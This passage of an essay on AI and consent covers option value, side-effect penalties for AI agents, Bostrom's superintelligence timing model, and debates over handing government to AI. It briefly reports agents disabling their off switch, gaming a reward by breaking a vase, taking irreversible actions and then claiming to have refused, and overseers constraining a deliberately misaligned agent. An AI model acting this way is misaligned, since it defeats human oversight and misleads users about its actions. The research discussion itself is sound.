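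People may also hand over their decisions gradually, and a test of single messages would miss this. The study of Claude conversations had a similar limit because it looked at one transcript at a time. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a test that uses longer, more realistic conversations and looks for supportive behaviour as well as harm. Vector Institute's *When AI helps too much* presents a test for emotional support, where an assistant that answers too quickly and guides too strongly may begin to replace a person's own thinking.

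A further test could vary what the user asks for. All the imaginary users would have the same problem, but half would want help thinking through a decision and half would want the assistant to make the decision for them. An assistant that gave both groups the same reply would be ignoring the wishes of at least one group.

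## Why does it matter whether an outcome can be undone?

Someone who takes an assistant's bad advice about a holiday can ignore its advice next year. But if an AI planner has demolished her street, she can't go home, even if the planner admits its mistake.

Economists showed half a century ago that being able to undo a choice has value. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers the development of wild land, and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) considers a ring road that would cut through public forests around Paris. A government can still build the road later if it keeps the forest, but it can't get the old forest back once it has cut it down. Henry proved that planners who treat the average of the possible futures as certain make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

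### The value of keeping a choice open

In the simplest version of the model, which Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates, a planner can develop a piece of land now or preserve it and decide again in the next period. By then, the planner will know which use is worth more. Option value is what the planner gains by being able to use that knowledge:

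option value = E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

*D* and *P* are the later benefits of development and preservation, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. If the planner learns the facts before choosing, the expected benefit is E[max(*D*, *P*)]. If the planner chooses now, based on the averages, it is max(E[*D*], E[*P*]). Option value, the difference between the two, can't be negative, because a planner who knows the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them.

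Suppose an AI offers a town a change that will turn out to be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Turning it down is worth 0.

| What the town does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the change for good | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 | 1.2 |
| Waits to learn which it is, at a cost of 1 | 0.6 × 10 − 1 | 5.0 |
| Adopts it now, with an exit that limits the bad case to −2 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 | 5.2 |

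Waiting is better than adopting the change for good as long as the loss from waiting is less than the option value of 4.8 (6 − 1.2). A town that looked only at the average would adopt the change for good, because 1.2 is above zero.

A working exit can be better still, because the town gets the benefits straight away if the change is good. In this example, it is better than waiting as long as the town loses less than 2.5 points getting out of the bad case. But the exit has to be reliable. If it fails one time in ten and leaves the town with the full loss of 12, adopting now is worth only 4.8, and the town should wait.

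Waiting is worthwhile only if the town learns something. Otherwise it loses 1 point and faces the same gamble, which is then worth 0.2. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, accordingly says option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Fisher adds that information is valuable only to someone who can still act on it. The AI planner's second survey found that 200 people did not approve of their new lives, but if they can't leave and the operators can't change the scheme, the finding can't help them.

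The 1974 model assumes that the facts emerge with time, whether or not anyone acts. But people often learn what a way of life is like only by living it, and in those cases a trial they can leave teaches them more than waiting would. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* covers the extreme case, in which an investor can undo an investment completely and uncertainty gives no reason to delay. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favours caution more widely than economists had recognised, but not when people strongly prefer to spread benefits evenly over time.

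### Reasons about welfare and reasons about permission

Option value is about welfare. If the town knew for certain that the change was worth +10, a way to undo it would add nothing to the change's expected value, but many residents would still want one.

If the planner's score leaves out something important, such as old friendships, the operators can correct the score at any time, but they can correct the results only while people can still go back. The measurement gap therefore gives us a welfare reason to care whether an outcome can be undone. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, unless designers specify an agent's goal in astronomical detail, a capable enough agent that maximises it will cause a catastrophe, and would do better to act with no information about the goal at all. An agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can do some good with the same rough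 goal. The proof concerns an agent with a fixed goal, so designers who can stop the agent and revise its goal are in a better position.

If people can't withdraw their consent, a scheme may continue without their permission. One of the planner's 400 volunteers may decide after three months that she no longer wants it to choose her friends. If it carries on, it does so without her permission, even if her satisfaction keeps rising. Some irreversible acts are still acceptable. People can validly agree to donate a kidney, for example, but they have to know that they are agreeing to something permanent. Agreeing to try a scheme doesn't meet that condition.

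Children born in the planner's town have complaints about both welfare and permission. They may need things that its founders didn't foresee, and they never agreed to live under the scheme. But nobody can ask people anything before they exist, and every generation inherits roads and laws that it didn't choose. Their complaint about permission therefore has to be that the founders took away a decision that would have been theirs as adults. The founders do this if they drain a lake, but not if they pass a law that the children can later repeal.

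Being able to undo an outcome does not make up for imposing it without consent. If the planner moves the 600 refusers against their will and lets them go home the next day, it wrongs them much less than if they could not return, but it has still overridden their refusal and made them pack twice.

### Nozick's communities

Nozick, who invented the experience machine, also proposed a utopia based on the right to leave. People would found many different communities and move between them. A community could ban books or make its members share their income, but it could not stop anyone from leaving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes this as a discovery procedure. Nobody knows which way of living suits which people, so people try different communities, and unpopular ones have to change or shrink.

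The framework lets people live out their own ideal and try to persuade everyone else to join them. It restrains only those Nozick called "imperialistic" utopians, who would force everyone into one pattern.

If the framework may restrain them because nobody knows enough to choose for others, the justification is about welfare and would not apply to a planner that knew which community suited each person. If it may restrain them because forcing people is wrong, the justification is about permission and applies whatever the planner knows. Nozick wanted this part of his case to stand without his earlier arguments for individual rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may, because anyone who recognises how little we know has reason to prefer voluntary experiments.

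A right to leave makes it hard to run a scheme that few people want. About 6% of Israeli adults in the 1970s had chosen to live in a kibbutz, a commune whose members share property. Nozick treated this as a fair test of how many people would choose socialism if they had a decent alternative. He suspected that socialists were tempted to use force because so few people would volunteer. The planner's operators, with 400 volunteers out of 1,000, might also be tempted to use force.

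Nozick acknowledged that leaving would be harder in practice than in theory. Moving is expensive, and some communities would try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. A community might also have paid for someone's education in return for a promise to stay and work. He also saw that "if you don't like it, leave" is a poor answer to someone who has spent most of her life in a place that is now changing. He suggested that people could protect themselves by joining under a contract that compensates them for later changes.

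When leaving is hard, staying is weak evidence that someone is content. If a woman would be 2 points better off elsewhere but would lose 3 by moving, she will stay, and the planner may count her as satisfied.

### The waiting room with four doors

Karnofsky imagines a world that avoids most of these problems. Everyone starts in a waiting room with four doors. One leads to today's world without disease, hunger and the like, and another leads to constant pleasure. The other two lead to worlds where nobody has to work to survive and people make elaborate art and games. In one of these, people also suffer much less from failure and jealousy. Anyone can design another world and add a door. People live long enough to spend about two periods of 60 to 70 years behind each door.

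Each person also decides how to reconsider the choice. She can remember the waiting room and return whenever she silently recites a pass code, or forget it and find herself back there after ten years. People who remember the waiting room can't reliably convince the others that it exists, which protects the choice to forget.

Suppose a woman chooses to forget and is miserable from the end of her second year. She doesn't know there is anywhere else to go, and she won't believe a friend who tells her. Because of her earlier consent, she spends eight years in a life she would now refuse. She could have protected herself by setting a condition in advance, such as an early return after six months of misery. Somebody would then have to watch her and judge when she had met it.

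Changes in what she wants are harder to guard against, because she may never want to reverse them. After ten years of constant pleasure she would probably choose another ten, whatever she thought when she went in. She would be free to leave, but her decision to stay would be as hard to interpret as the approval of people whom the planner has had a year to shape. Even so, bringing her back to the waiting room is better than leaving a door unlocked, because then she can't stay by doing nothing.

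Other people's choices can also make leaving harder. In the planner's town, a man who wants his old flat back will find somebody living in it. If nearly everyone joins a scheme, the schools and shops outside it may close. Suppose the loss from getting out of the bad case rises from 2 points to 4 during the year it takes the town to recognise its mistake. Adopting the change with an exit is then worth 4.4, less than waiting.

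### Penalties for closing off options

AI researchers have tried to make systems preserve options without having to list every option that matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate the problem with two tasks. A robot crossing a room breaks a vase that stands on the shortest path, and a robot making an omelette breaks some eggs. Neither can undo what it did, but only the omelette required breaking anything. Their solution is to subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

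score = task reward − β × *d*

*d* = the average, over all situations *s*, of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*), 0)

*R* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the agent can reach *s*. The baseline is the situation we compare with the present one, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. So *d*, called relative reachability, measures how much the agent has put out of its own reach. Suppose β is 10 and breaking the vase or the eggs makes 4 out of 10 situations unreachable, so *d* is 0.4. The penalty is β × *d*, or 4 points. This stops a robot from breaking the vase to save time worth 1 point, but not from making an omelette worth 50.

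The choice of baseline can make the agent behave badly. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. An agent that uses the starting situation as its baseline takes the sushi away, because nobody can restore that situation once the customer has eaten. This preserves an option but overrides the customer's choice to eat. In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

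Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed from this work, uses goals instead of situations. Designers give the agent a set of additional goals and penalise it for any action that changes how well it could achieve them, for better or worse. Penalising improvements makes it harder for the agent to do good. But when Krakovna and colleagues penalised only losses, measured against a baseline of never acting, agents disabled their off switch. Agents penalised for changes in either direction left it alone.

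These tests used tiny grid worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that calculating relative reachability exactly is impractical in anything more complex. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the additional goals with scores from several overseers and adjust the penalty as the agent makes mistakes. This method allowed weak overseers to constrain a stronger, deliberately misaligned coding agent.

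*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. This is a serious flaw when the agent is the AI planner. If the planner moves a woman out of her home and keeps the keys, it loses almost no options, because it could move her back tomorrow, and so it incurs almost no penalty. But she can't go back unless the planner lets her. A measure of what people can reach, like the one Heitzig and Potham propose, is closer to what she needs.

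Researchers also ask whether the actions of current AI agents can be reversed. *POLAR* (2026) gives an agent's action the most credit if another action exactly reverses it, less if the agent can only compensate for part of the loss, and none if the effect is permanent. An action that can be reversed until a deadline gets credit only until then. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model can't make an irreversible action any easier to undo. Engineers have to change the agent's tools or leave the irreversible steps until last.

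Being able to undo an action doesn't help people much if they don't know it needs undoing. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on tasks such as a cancellation where more than one record matched the request. In one version of the test, four of 13 agents went ahead between 21 and 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. In another version, 12 agents went ahead at least some of the time, and 11 of them told the user in at most half of those runs. *AgentAbstain* (2026) also describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

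### When keeping options open does harm

Doing nothing can be irreversible too. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing. If the agent's penalty is measured against doing nothing, it isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. In real life, people die while others wait for better evidence, and opportunities may disappear. In the town's case, waiting is better than adopting the change for good unless the chance of losing the offer is above about 63%. But any chance of losing the offer makes adopting the change with an exit more attractive than waiting.

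Some agreements are useful because people can't easily leave them. If either side can abandon a peace treaty overnight, neither has much reason to disarm. A kibbutz may require members to share their wages if they want to stay, because sharing is the point of living there.

Other options should be closed, such as the option of owning people. A country that abolishes slavery has good reason to make it very hard to bring back, even though this limits what later voters can do, because the ban protects everyone's ability to leave. A simple count of options would not distinguish this option from ones worth keeping. Nozick was less protective of individuals, and thought that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. That would respect his decision when he makes it, but he could not leave if he later changed his mind.

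### Settling the long-run future

The same disagreement arises over the future of humanity. In *Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) suggests that humanity may have a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that its future might then be less than 10% as good as it could be. At 80% and 10%, guaranteeing survival would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future (0.2 × 0.1), while guaranteeing the best future if humanity survives would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9).

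MacAskill thinks that committing to a particular vision of the future today would be "a great mistake", because we have almost no idea what the best futures are like. He would first aim for viatopia, his term for a state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. He thinks this would probably involve very little risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views to flourish, and careful decisions that leave many futures open.

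Supporters of an early settlement can reply that the future may not stay open to change for long. MacAskill himself expects that developments with very persistent effects will come soon, and if careful people wait, somebody less careful may decide for them.

Suppose a vision chosen today has a 10% chance of leading to the best future and otherwise leads to one that is 10% as good. Its expected value is 19% of the best. If deliberating first raises the chance of success to 50%, the expected value rises to 55%, provided that nobody seizes control in the meantime and ruins everything. Deliberation is therefore better unless the risk of a takeover is above about 65%. If deliberation raises the chance of success only to 20%, that threshold falls to about 32%. These probabilities are invented, but the example shows that the choice depends on how much people would learn and how safely they could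 wait.

MacAskill leaves aside whether a great future also requires a just or legitimate process, so his warning is mainly about ignorance. People who knew which future was best could say that the warning did not apply to them. They would still have to justify their choice to everyone alive who had not agreed to it, and to later generations who could no longer choose anything else.

MacAskill includes explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. The AI planner's operators could apply this by ending the scheme after five years unless the residents vote to renew it. Nobody would have to remember a pass code, and children who had grown up in the meantime could vote. But the vote would offer a real choice only if the town could still manage without the planner.

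## Can anyone gamble with everyone's life for everyone's benefit?

A five-year trial protects people only if they survive it. Some AI researchers think superintelligence could kill everyone, and some of them also think it could cure ageing and most diseases. Whoever launches such a system gambles on behalf of people who cannot opt out, and if it goes badly, nobody will be left to reverse the decision.

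In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates when this gamble would lengthen people's lives. He takes what he calls a person-affecting stance, counting only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal stance would also count the future generations who would never be born if humanity died out. Much of his earlier work took the impersonal stance, but here he leaves it for a later analysis.

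### Risky surgery for a fatal condition

Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, while everyone alive today will die unless medicine improves enormously. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will certainly die without an operation that could itself be fatal.

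In his simplest model, the choice is to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they lived. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years (1/0.0007). If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

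(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

1 − *x* > 40/1,400 ≈ 0.029

*x* < 0.971

So the launch lengthens the average life if the chance of catastrophe is below about 97%. Even with a 90% chance that everyone would die immediately, people could expect to live 140 more years on average.

The threshold is this high because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%. The model also assumes that everyone who survives gets the longer life. If only half of the survivors did, the threshold would still be 94%, down from 97%, but the other half would have faced the same risk for no gain.

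### How long to wait

Waiting makes sense if researchers can use the time to make the launch safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed proportion each year, while people keep dying of other causes. The best time to launch is then:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *r* is the rate at which the risk falls, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, *r* is 0.105 and the best time to launch is in 9.4 years, when the risk is down to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would cut the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year and miss a launch that would have succeeded.

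Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in three steps. This table gives the recommended delay when the risk falls by 10% a year. The last column applies his assumptions to the simpler choice between launching now and never launching.

| Version of the model | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Highest risk worth taking, now or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
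| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 97% |
| Also discounts the future by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 44% |
| Also makes life after the launch twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 72% |
| Also gives extra years diminishing value | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 61% |

The 97% threshold depends on valuing a year of life many centuries from now as much as next year. Discounting by 3% a year cuts the threshold by more than half. The recommended delays change much less. In the last version, a launch after 8.4 years would still carry a 20.6% risk of killing everyone, and at a risk of 5% the recommendation in all four versions is to launch immediately.

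Slower safety research can also make an earlier launch better, because waiting then reduces the risk only slightly. With an initial risk of 50%, the best delay in the simplest version is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but zero if it falls by 1%. Very fast progress shortens the wait too, since researchers soon finish most of the work.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. He therefore often finds it best to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. The pause has option value if developers can test the system during it, because they can launch early after good results and hold back after bad ones.

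Bostrom acknowledges that his models leave out future generations and the possible interests of digital minds, and that they treat the launch date as something one person could set. In practice, a badly designed pause might move development to less careful countries or into the military, or become a permanent ban. For these reasons, he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

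### The patients who refuse

A patient with heart disease can refuse surgery, but a launch would affect everyone, including people who had refused it. The same risk can be worth taking for one person and not for another. With the 3% discount, someone who expects to live 5 more years would gain from an immediate launch, compared with never launching, at any risk below 87%. Someone who expects to live 70 more years would gain only if the risk were below 31%. At a risk of 50%, the launch would be good for the first person and bad for the second, and either one's choice would bind them both.

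Bostrom recognises this conflict. He argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best launch date forward. But this weighting only changes how the model adds up people's interests, and doesn't let anyone refuse the launch.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a utilitarian planner decide when to operate. People may want their children to have good lives, or want the world not to end. Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that we can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He added that people also want their parents to live, which favours an earlier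 launch.

This is a fair defence of doing the calculation but a weaker one of the comparison with surgery, because a surgeon tells each patient about that patient's own prospects. Even if she found that surgery was worthwhile on average for the whole ward, she would still have to ask each patient. Bostrom also said that less than fully legitimate processes will probably decide the outcome, so it is useful to know which way to nudge them. He may be right about how the decision will be made, but that does not give anyone permission to make it.

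Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe in his models can also stand for the expected share of people who die. The models therefore score a 20% chance of killing everyone the same as the certain death of a randomly chosen fifth of humanity, if the survivors get the same long lives. One reader objected that the second deal is plainly horrible. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat killing a random group differently from letting technology advance, even if the measured results are the same. That seems right, but those reasons have to come from something other than the measured results, and one could be that nobody gave permission.

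The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had already argued that AI companies need permission. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it starts to rise. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two members of his family. The driver asks them first. Häggström contrasts him with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström thought it might put at risk.

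Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to answer that people are confused about what they really want and that Bostrom's model captures it better. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he opposes a kind that could kill everyone.

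Häggström also criticises Bostrom for including cases in which the best choice is to launch immediately at a risk of 95%. In the simplest timing model, this happens only if safety research makes no progress, and with the 3% discount the best choice in the same case is never to launch. Häggström's guess about what people would accept may be right about healthy people in their thirties but wrong about people who have a year to live.

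### The people who die waiting

The taxi in Häggström's example saves five minutes, while a successful launch could save billions of lives. Suppose one passenger is having a heart attack and will die unless the taxi jumps the bridge, while the other, who is healthy, begs the driver to wait. Jumping would risk the healthy passenger's life without permission, but if the driver waits, the sick passenger will die, although she would gladly have taken the risk.

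People who want to halt AI development have to answer her. At the present rate, about 580 million people would die during even the 9.4-year delay in Bostrom's example. Superintelligence might not have saved all of them, but many might have accepted a risk of 5% or even 20% for the chance of a cure, and nobody would have asked them about the delay either.

Shiffrin's distinction between preventing harm and giving a pure benefit supports Bostrom's case more than it supported the AI planner's. The planner improved lives that were already going fairly well, whereas a cure for fatal diseases would be closer to a rescue. But Shiffrin's rescuer broke the arm of the same woman he saved, and she could not be asked for consent. A launch could kill a healthy twenty-year-old who might otherwise have lived another sixty years and who could be asked.

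The two passengers' complaints also differ, because jumping exposes the healthy man to a new danger, while waiting leaves the sick woman with one she already had. Patients don't usually have a right to a treatment that requires risking a stranger's life. Still, we let ambulances speed through traffic without asking the other people on the road, even though it slightly endangers them. The healthy man's refusal would be a poor reason to let the woman die if the danger to him were one in a million, but a very good reason if it were one in five.

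The number of people who die during a halt also depends on what else can help them. Supporters of a halt often say that narrower AI tools could cure diseases without superintelligence. If they are right, fewer people would die waiting, and Bostrom agrees that better medicine, especially against ageing, would make a longer delay worthwhile.

### What could stand in for everyone's consent?

Requiring unanimous agreement would respect every refusal, but it would also give everyone a veto. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, we would expect eight vetoes. Young children could not agree at all. Häggström accepts that this standard would amount to a ban, which even he considers a bit much. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that we should not call any weaker standard "informed consent", because it would take away the individual's right to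 opt out. The rule also treats stopping as the default. If halting development needed unanimous consent too, people who would accept the risk could veto the halt, and neither continuing nor stopping would be allowed.

Häggström proposes that developers should get consent from a solid majority of the world's population, which would prevent a few executives from deciding for everyone. But if 60% of eight billion people voted to accept a 20% risk of extinction, the other 3.2 billion would face it against their will. People outvoted on speed limits have to accept the result, but the case for individual consent gets stronger as the risk and the effect on people's lives increase, and no decision could involve more of either. Children also could not vote, though they have the most years to lose.

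Elected representatives could study the evidence, demand tests and attach conditions, which voters can't do by ticking yes or no. Governments already approve nuclear plants on behalf of people who would rather not live near one. But few voters have chosen a representative based on the candidate's views on extinction. Häggström therefore wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. One country's legislature also can't represent the rest of the world, and only about 4% of the people at risk are American.

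Häggström finds a precedent in the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the danger and found it very unlikely, but recommended further work in their report. The test went ahead, and the atmosphere did not ignite. An elected government ran the project, but it had not told its own citizens or people in other countries about the danger.

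Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, so developers would have to offer something in advance, such as guaranteed access to any treatments and a share of the profits. This would deal with the unfairness of asking people to risk their lives for benefits that only others receive, and it might persuade some to agree. But a person who turns down the offer has still refused the risk. In Bostrom's model, the average person already has a very large expected gain, and people can decline that too.

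The remaining standard limits the risk itself. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction we would accept in return for the benefits of AI, and put his own at 2%. He argues that AI might help humanity survive other dangers it faces. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people means 160 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur in two and a half years.

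Häggström points out that a limit like this can't apply to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk of human extinction, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. For 20 releases to carry a total risk of 2%, each could carry only about 0.1%. Applying the limit also requires estimating the risk, and Häggström says no reliable estimates exist. He thinks the risk from continued development is well above 10% and that developers should have to show otherwise before they deploy a system.

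Combining a low limit on total risk with approval by a large majority would answer more objections than either would alone. The limit would restrict what the majority could impose on people who refuse, and the vote would stop developers from setting the limit themselves. Some people would still face a risk they had rejected, as they do whenever an ambulance passes. Imposing that risk is much easier to defend if it is closer in size to the ambulance's than to the 20.6% in Bostrom's last model.

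### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon among its supporters. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

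The second condition would still apply if scientists met the first, so a company that could prove its system was safe would also need public support. Under the statement, good results can't replace permission. But the statement doesn't define "strong" or specify which public has to agree. Support from two-thirds of Americans might satisfy some signers, while others might want a vote in every country.

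The signatories also disagree about how much they are asking for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, says the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense and only requires adequate safety measures. His description covers the first condition well but leaves out the second. The actor Stephen Fry says there is no need to build superintelligence at all.

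The institute released a poll of Americans alongside the statement. In it, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the present, largely unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because people who don't support the status quo may be undecided or want some other change. The 64% figure doesn't measure outright opposition to superintelligence either, since some of those people might welcome a safe one.

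In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered US voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two. Some of them may accept the risk, but others may think that politicians can't do anything about it, or may not have taken the question seriously, so a developer could not treat their answers as permission to take the risk.

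In a survey that the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) published in July, 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong no matter how large its benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. These questions were about AI in general, so someone could disagree with both statements and still oppose superintelligence.

None of these surveys asked people what chance of extinction they would accept. To find out, pollsters could describe the possible benefits, including a much longer life, and ask whether people would agree to a launch at a risk of 0.1%, 1%, 5% or 20%. They would need to ask in many countries and report the answers by age and health, since the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch. They could also ask whether, at each level of risk, it would be acceptable to go ahead if a third of the world said no, a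 question Bostrom's model cannot represent.

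## Could people legitimately hand government to an AI?

If humanity survives the launch of superintelligence, somebody will still have to govern. Some people who work on AI think the AI should eventually do it, and call this transfer of authority "handover" or "handoff". In November 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies argued publicly about whether anyone should want it.

### The dispute of November 2026

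On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions, so outsiders can't tell how many employees think this. The article also mentioned an old slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". In *Being Against Handoverism*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that the company fully approved it.

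Rival executives had already objected to handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Yet Wang also found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control once superintelligence was 1,000 times more capable than people, as Nash reported in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’*. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a cure for cancer in return for losing all control over the future "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Altman's remark leaves open whether people would be right to refuse, since a sales pitch can also fail because customers misjudge what is good for them.

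Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the Axios story in a post on X, which NDTV Profit reprinted. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He thinks the same argument rules out government by AI, so his objection would apply even if an AI were proven to govern better than any parliament.

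Some critics don't believe Dario Amodei's denial that he supports handing government to AI. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. In February 2026, Amodei had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. But Mills quotes him as saying that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions, and Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with his other public statements. Amodei's earlier remarks fit his denial only if letting an AI make a life-critical decision is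 different from letting it govern.

### When a task becomes government

Amodei himself distinguishes an AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, from one that runs the world. He thinks such automation will save many lives but may also eliminate jobs or take away activities that people would rather do themselves.

Delegating a long series of tasks to an AI can turn into letting it govern. Suppose a city lets an AI time its traffic lights, then choose which roads to repair, then set the transport budget, and finally set the taxes that pay for it. At the start, the council has picked the aim, shorter journeys, and can measure whether the AI achieves it. By the end, the AI is deciding how much of everyone's money should go to roads instead of schools. It is choosing between aims on which residents disagree, and its choices bind people who never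 chose to use it. Residents who dislike the tax still have to pay it, unlike passengers who can avoid driverless cars by taking the bus.

By this test, designing a cancer drug is a task, and deciding who gets the drug first is government. Distributing an economy's resources is government too, even if the AI derives its principles from human values. Some "life-critical" decisions are tasks, such as braking for a pedestrian, while others are government, such as choosing which patient receives a kidney.

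Having a human sign each decision doesn't necessarily limit the AI to performing tasks. An official who reviews 400 of an AI's decisions on welfare claims in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If the official rejects almost none and couldn't explain most of them, the AI is deciding the claims.

An AI can also hold great power without deciding much. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's distinction between decision-handoff, in which AIs make the decisions, and trust-handoff, in which AIs could ruin us and we rely on them not to. An army of AI soldiers that always obeyed a parliament would involve little decision-handoff but a lot of trust-handoff.

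Companies decide for themselves to build the next AI model, but the result may affect everyone. Amodei says he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. Anthropic said in its stock market filing, quoted by The Straits Times, that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a legitimate process would begin by asking whether to build such systems at all, and that nobody voted on that. The objection applies equally to Altman and Wang, whose companies are also building them.

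### The case for handing over

In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander distinguishes handover, which is meant to serve people, from "successionism", the view that AIs should take over even at humanity's expense. He sees the state as a service provider that supplies public order, coordination and redistribution. We would let robots collect rubbish if they did it better than humans, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently.

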